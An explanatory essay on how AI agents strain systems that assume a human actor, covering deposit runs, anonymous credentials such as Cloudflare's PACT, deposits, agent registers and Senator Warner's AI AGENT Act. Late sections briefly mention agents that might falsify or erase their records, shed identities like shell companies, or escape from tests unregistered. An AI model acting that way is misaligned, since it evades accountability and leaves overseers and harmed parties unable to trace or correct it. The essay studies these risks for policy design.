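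On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. The next day, customers withdrew about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* puts the withdrawals at more than $40 billion, and American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts them at $42 billion. Managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and California's banking regulator closed the bank that day. By comparison, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank that failed in 2008, took ten days to withdraw about $17 billion.

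Speed was only one cause of the bank's failure, and no AI agents were involved. The Federal Reserve blames the bank's managers, who had left it exposed to rising interest rates, and its own supervisors, who were slow to act. It says stricter liquidity rules might not have saved the bank.

The FDIC (2026), which insures US deposits up to $250,000, later used transaction records to study which depositors ran. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026) reports that 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured. According to American Banker, the largest depositors at this bank and two others that failed that spring were the most likely to withdraw their money, mostly by wire transfer. Fully insured depositors "generally did not run", according to the study, as quoted by Banking Dive. They could presumably have moved their money just as quickly, but they had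 little reason to. An agent managing $5,000 of insured savings also has little reason to withdraw them from a failing bank, but it may move them out of a healthy one for a better interest rate.

### Savings that look for a better rate

Most people rarely switch banks to get better terms. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) examines when and why customers open and close bank accounts. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, about 94% of depositors keep their account each year, and fewer than a fifth of closures are by people looking for better terms. Customers who bank online switch slightly less than others. Making switching easier has therefore not been enough to get people to do it, but a software agent could do it without being reminded.

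Automatic savings apps already exist, but their developers had to write fixed rules for them. The newsletter Fintech Takes points out that an AI agent could instead take an instruction such as "maximize my bank account's interest income" and work out where to move the money.

Savers would gain from this. Egan and colleagues modeled competition between banks to estimate what would happen if every depositor were always looking for a better account. Banks' profit margins on deposits would fall by about half, and savers would earn about 0.36 percentage points more, or $72 a year on $20,000. A saver whose $20,000 earns nothing today could gain $600 a year by moving it to an account that pays 3%.

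In the same model, two large banks would each have had a more than 20% chance of default after the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023 if none of their customers had been slow to move their money. Customers' inertia was measured, but the gain to savers and the risk to banks were simulated for an extreme case in which everybody shops around all the time. If one customer in ten used such an agent, both effects would presumably be much smaller.

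Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have looked at what faster deposits would do to lending. Levy and Ramaswamy, in *Tokenized deposits could affect bank liquidity, maturity transformation*, consider bank deposits in the form of digital tokens that can move between banks instantly. They note that AI agents could, in theory, switch such deposits to another bank without the customer doing anything. To estimate how long a bank can safely lend its deposits at a fixed rate, they use a simple formula:

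effective duration = average life × (1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of a change in market interest rates that banks pass on to depositors. If the average dollar stays for five years and *β* is 0.44, the duration is 2.8 years. Agents could shorten the average stay and raise *β*, since banks would have to match market rates to keep the money. With an average stay of four years and a *β* of 0.6, the duration would be 1.6 years.

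Levy and Ramaswamy calculate that a 10% shorter average life would reduce banks' capacity for long-term lending by the equivalent of $580 billion in ten-year loans, out of about $7 trillion. A 10% rise in *β* would reduce it by $700 billion. These are calculations rather than forecasts, and the two economists deliberately take no view on how likely deposit tokens are to be widely adopted. Banks could also keep lending by borrowing more in bond markets, but loans would then probably cost more. Mortgage borrowers and small businesses would pay for some of savers' gains.

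The closest thing to measured evidence comes from Brazil, where a free system called Pix has let people send money between banks instantly and at any hour since 2020. Levy and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 paper which found that banks whose customers used Pix more held more government bonds and other liquid assets, and lent less. Brazilians mostly make these payments themselves, so the finding is about speed, not agents. But it suggests that banks hold more liquid assets when money can leave quickly, even if no run ever happens.

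### Would agents panic?

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a run can destroy a sound bank. The bank pays the first withdrawals from cash, then has to sell assets at a discount. Each withdrawal weakens the bank, so a depositor who expects others to leave is safer leaving first.

Anand and colleagues simulated a similar choice with AI investors, which had to decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The programs that learn by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive every investor leaving. During training they had sometimes lost everything by staying, while withdrawing always paid a little, so they learned to withdraw every time. The other investors were language models, the technology behind most AI agents, and none of them withdrew when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was middling, identical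 models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some withdrew while others stayed.

This simulation is mildly reassuring about household agents, but it covers only one simple game. Millions of savers may use the same few agents, which would read the same news within seconds of each other. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly says in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading agents could amplify market swings if they respond alike to the same triggers. She adds that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

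Agents could also make runs less likely. A company treasurer's agent could spread cash among many banks and keep each balance under the insurance limit, so the company would have much less reason to join a run on any of them. The agent would still move the deposits quickly for a better rate.

### Who can stop the system?

Breeden suggests that markets may need kill switches that stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, and says it is unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds without harming its reputation, but a bank that stops paying out for even an hour confirms its customers' fears.

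When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the weekend gave the authorities time to respond. The bank closed on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had promised to protect all its depositors, including the uninsured. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week, though the GAO, which audits the US government, says it is unclear what would have happened without the guarantee. Payment systems that run around the clock, combined with agents that operate continuously, would remove that weekend pause.

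The other remedies cost money even in years without bank runs. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) lists more equity, more liquid assets and wider deposit insurance, and warns that each has side effects. A bank that keeps more of its deposits in cash and government bonds has less to lend. Wider insurance gives customers less reason to care whether their bank is well managed.

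Regulators could repair share trading because nearly every order goes through a licensed broker to one of a few exchanges, which record it to a fraction of a second. They knew which firms to regulate and could reconstruct Knight's mistake server by server, and the exchanges could cancel 20,000 absurd trades. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warns in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective even elsewhere in finance, in private markets and other markets without a central exchange.

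Most of what AI agents do is outside finance. An agent that sends emails, edits databases or signs up for accounts deals with a different organisation each time. Each organisation can set its own rate limit, but none can see what the agent does elsewhere or stop it everywhere.

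## What could replace the assumption that a person is acting?

Outside finance, AI agents deal with organisations without going through an exchange or broker, so each organisation needs its own substitute for the person it used to rely on. The ticket seller relied on seven things about a human buyer, and the table lists the closest substitute for each.

| A human buyer | Closest substitute |
|---|---|
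| is in one place at a time | A token that only one request can use at a time |
| works at human pace | A rate limit tied to something scarce |
| spends her own time | A fee or a deposit |
| pays attention | None |
| intends the purchase | A record of what she told the agent |
| has one identity | Proof of personhood |
| has something to lose | A deposit, or a register that leads to a responsible person |

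Attention has no good substitute, since people who are asked to approve an agent's steps mostly just approve them. A statute can require developers and websites to use the substitutes that do exist, but it can't supply any of these properties itself. Most of the proposals have not been put into practice.

### One credential per person

*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a version called *personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person only one, which they could use on many websites without anyone being able to link the visits. World ID, a commercial scheme, scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice.

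If buyers had to show such a credential, the four-ticket limit would work again, because a tout with 500 email addresses would still have only one credential from each issuer. However, the credential would not slow purchases to human speed.

Websites could instead ask for identity documents, but users would lose much of their privacy. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, warns that badly designed age checks could produce a "citizen-level transcript of everything you do online", and that sites funded by advertising have a strong reason to keep the data. The alternative is *anonymous credentials*, which let people prove that they meet a condition without saying who they are. The blog traces them to the cryptographer David Chaum's work in the 1980s.

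### How PACT would work

On June 22, 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a protocol it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT requires less than proof of personhood does. Mozilla (2026) argues that a site doesn't need to know who a visitor is, or even whether the visitor is human, as long as it knows that the visitor is within a rate limit and that the limit is tied to something an attacker can't cheaply get in bulk.

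Suppose a woman pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address. The VPN company vouches for her by giving her browser a few single-use tokens, called endorsements. When she first visits a ticket site, her browser swaps an endorsement for a credential that contains a hidden counter. On later visits, the browser presents the credential, which shows the site only whether the counter is high enough to let her in. The site can raise the counter if she behaves well and lower it if she doesn't, without learning its value. It can also refuse to return the credential, which ends her access.

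The site can't link two visits to the same person or identify which company vouched for her. It accepts each endorsement only once, so she can't reuse one to get a fresh counter. One of PACT's building blocks, a token that only one request can use at a time, also restores the assumption that a visitor is in one place. Schlesinger describes these tokens in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* and notes that Cloudflare and Google are exploring their use to limit AI agents.

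A user can let her own AI agent carry her credential. If the agent misbehaves, her counter falls, so she has something to lose. According to the technical draft *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the site can't tell from the credential whether she or the agent is visiting. That protects her from sites that block all automation, but it also means a shop couldn't use PACT to find out whether an agent is placing an order. Developers could also vouch for their own agents separately, which would let sites treat those agents differently.

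PACT's main weakness is that a site can't see which company vouched for a visitor, so it has to treat all vouching companies alike. Mozilla expects sites to set everyone's starting access to suit the least reliable of them. If the ticket site accepts a VPN subscription that costs £5, a tout who earns £200 from each account will buy subscriptions, but the price would stop a spammer whose accounts earn a few pence each. So PACT looks much more promising against spam and scraping than against touts. TechSpot reports that vouching companies are supposed to have "strong knowledge of personhood", but that nobody has made clear what this means.

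Parts of PACT are already in use, but the system as a whole is untested. Since 2022 Apple has given its users anonymous tokens built on Privacy Pass, an earlier protocol, and Mozilla says their use has shown that rate limits are effective for websites. PACT's designers met in May 2026, and Schlesinger (2026) reported that they would seek wider feedback at a side meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body. The IETF has opened a mailing list for the design, but the list does not belong to a working group, and the July draft has no official standing. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, confirmed on July 31 that websites could not yet use PACT. Mozilla says many details are unsettled and the system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

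### Lending, selling and being left out

A credential shows that a person once obtained it, but somebody else may be using it now. Lending it to a shopping agent is harmless if the agent buys two seats for the owner, but selling it to a ticket tout is harmful. Anonymity makes selling safer because nobody can trace the credential back to the seller.

Pomcor's *Credential Sharing*, an older blog post, discusses two remedies for credential sharing suggested by the cryptographer Anna Lysyanskaya. A site can limit how often a credential works, so that people who lend theirs can use it less. The site can also tie the credential to a physical trait, such as a fingerprint, which it checks and then discards.

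A usage limit discourages lending only if the owner wants the access herself. A woman with no interest in a concert loses nothing by renting out her credential for the day, and a tout who expects to make £200 could pay her £20. A fingerprint check at every purchase would make renting much harder, but it would also stop honest agents from buying, since the buyer would have to be present.

rud.is (2026), a commentator's site, predicts a trade in PACT tokens, and expects websites to respond by requiring device makers to certify each visitor's hardware. Google proposed something similar and abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla's objection to such schemes is that device makers would decide which systems count as acceptable, and websites could shut out any browser they disliked. People would also need approved, often expensive, devices to use the web.

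Even without hardware checks, PACT favours people who already have accounts and subscriptions. The commentator lists legitimate visitors whom companies are unlikely to vouch for, including archives, security researchers and users of Tor, a browser that hides their location. People with no identity documents, bank account or phone of their own would have similar trouble. Iris scans don't require documents, but people have to reach a scanner and be willing to use it.

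Mozilla replies that anyone without an endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as they do now. But if these alternatives are easy, attackers will use them instead of paying for endorsements, and if they are hard, they shut out the people they were meant to help. A news site could reasonably give visitors without an endorsement limited access. A benefits office can't ration access that way, and probably has to keep a staffed counter or phone line.

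### Deposits instead of effort

Systems that rely on the effort of submitting something can charge money instead, without identifying anyone. A fee costs every sender the same, but a deposit refunded for sound submissions mostly costs people who send bad ones.

Suppose a software project pays £500 for each report of a real security flaw. It also takes a £20 deposit with each report and keeps the deposit if the report is false. Someone sends in guesses written by a language model, and one in fifty describes a real flaw. On average, each guess earns £10 in rewards and loses £19.60 in deposits, so guessing no longer pays. A researcher who is right four times in five earns an average of £400 per report and loses £4. The deposit therefore separates good reports from bad ones, as effort did in Spence's theory.

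The project would have to adjust the deposit as models improve. If one guess in twenty were real, a guess would on average earn £25 and lose £19, so guessing would be profitable again. The project also gains from calling a report false, because it then keeps the deposit, so an outsider should probably settle disputes.

Deposits are less useful against touts, because the seller can't tell at the time of sale who will resell. A tout with 500 accounts and a £50 deposit on each would need £25,000. If the seller returned the money after a week, borrowing it at 10% a year would cost the tout only about £48. The tout would lose more than that only if the seller could find his tickets on a resale site and keep the deposits.

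The main objection to deposits is that they exclude the poor. A refund next month doesn't help someone who doesn't have £20 today, or has no bank card to pay with. Institutions could let people choose between paying a deposit and showing a credential or a record of good reports, but some newcomers would have none of these. Deposits also don't suit some institutions. People have a right to comment on a proposed regulation even if their argument is weak, and an agency that kept the deposits for comments it found worthless would in effect be fining its critics.

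These sums show how the incentives could work, but they are not evidence of how AI agents, or the people who send them, would respond to a real deposit.

### Whose agent is it?

If an agent places a thousand disputed orders, the shop can keep a deposit or lower a counter, but it still doesn't know whom to contact about them. A browser's user-agent string doesn't help because it is easy to fake.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The developer creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody with the developer's secret key, but not which of the developer's users sent the agent or what that user allowed it to buy.

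Somebody therefore has to keep a record connecting the agent to a person. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that human identity also depends on official records. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes. Modern companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, but AI agents have no equivalent.

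Hadfield and Koh consider requiring a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. This would give every agent a principal with something to lose, but it conflicts with existing law, which rarely makes people pay for harm they could not foresee or prevent. They also consider making the agent a legal person, like a company, with assets in its own name that a court could seize. Those assets would work like a permanent deposit and would limit how much a victim could recover from the agent.

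In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and establish who is liable for them. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a more detailed proposal from November 2026. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. AULA would register each AI system and tie it to one or more identified people or companies. It would also attach contract terms that software can read to the agent, and a program would check each act against those terms and the relevant law. In principle, the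 terms could include an £80 limit on concert seats, and the seller could find out who had set it. AULA is untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

Whoever runs a register also has to decide how long to keep an agent's mistakes on record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should face a permanent ban, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records.

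An agent might also abandon its record. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to using shell companies, because the agent keeps its abilities and money but sheds the identity that carries its debts. The paper proposes credentials that nobody can transfer, and cites maritime law, which can hold a ship liable when its owner is far away or unknown. But a ship is expensive and a court can keep it in port, whereas a developer can delete an agent and start another in a minute. Banning transfers stops people from selling a good record, but the register also has to track the person behind the agent to stop them from escaping a bad one.

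### Who would register?

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a congressman who introduced a bill on agent security in September 2026, complained that nobody can see agents on networks or "verify who built them". A register would help with agents whose developers cooperate, but those are usually the easiest to trace already. Criminals won't register their agents, and agents that escape from a test won't register themselves.

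Supporters can reply that a register doesn't have to include everyone if unregistered agents get less access. Wikimedia already gives higher limits to programs that identify themselves. Tiered access works well on channels built for programs, where the operator can demand a signature with every request, but much less well on ordinary web pages, where an unregistered agent can pose as a person and get a person's allowance. The site would then have to rely on detection systems that already miss many agents.

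Honest developers may also avoid registering, because large shops can use identification to shut out rivals' agents. Perplexity had the same reason not to label its shopping agent. Shops are unlikely to voluntarily give up the power to exclude these agents, so removing it probably requires a law.

### The AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft of such a law on June 29, 2026. He has since introduced it as Senate bill 5051, citing the Hugging Face break-in, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act.

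The bill would require certain large platforms to admit other companies' agents "on the same terms as a user" if the user has authorised them. In return, these "custodial user agents" would have to act in the user's best interests, according to a summary of the June draft from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) compares this duty to that of a fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages someone else's money. Agents would also have to protect users' data and show websites that they had valid authorisation, according to a one-page summary from Warner's office. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and the standards agency NIST would identify technical standards.

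These duties matter because a shop can offer its own agent. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* asks whose interests such an agent serves. Shoppers don't have to trust the shop's agent if they can bring one from another company and switch to a different one later.

The bill would also change developers' incentives, because registering could gain them access rather than lose it. This would address exclusion well on the platforms the bill covers, though smaller shops could presumably still refuse agents. The registry would also give the Federal Trade Commission control over access, and a slow or expensive approval process would favour large developers.

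The phrase "on the same terms as a user" contains its own assumption of human presence. A platform's written terms may limit each customer to four tickets, but they don't usually limit how fast customers can buy, because people were always slow. Registered agents could therefore buy every ticket to a concert in seconds without breaking a user's terms. Platforms would need some freedom to set speed limits or allocate tickets by lottery, and regulators would have to make sure platforms didn't use those rules to drive out competitors' agents.

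Congress may not settle any of this soon. In September 2026, Axios reported that other AI bills had gained little traction during the session.
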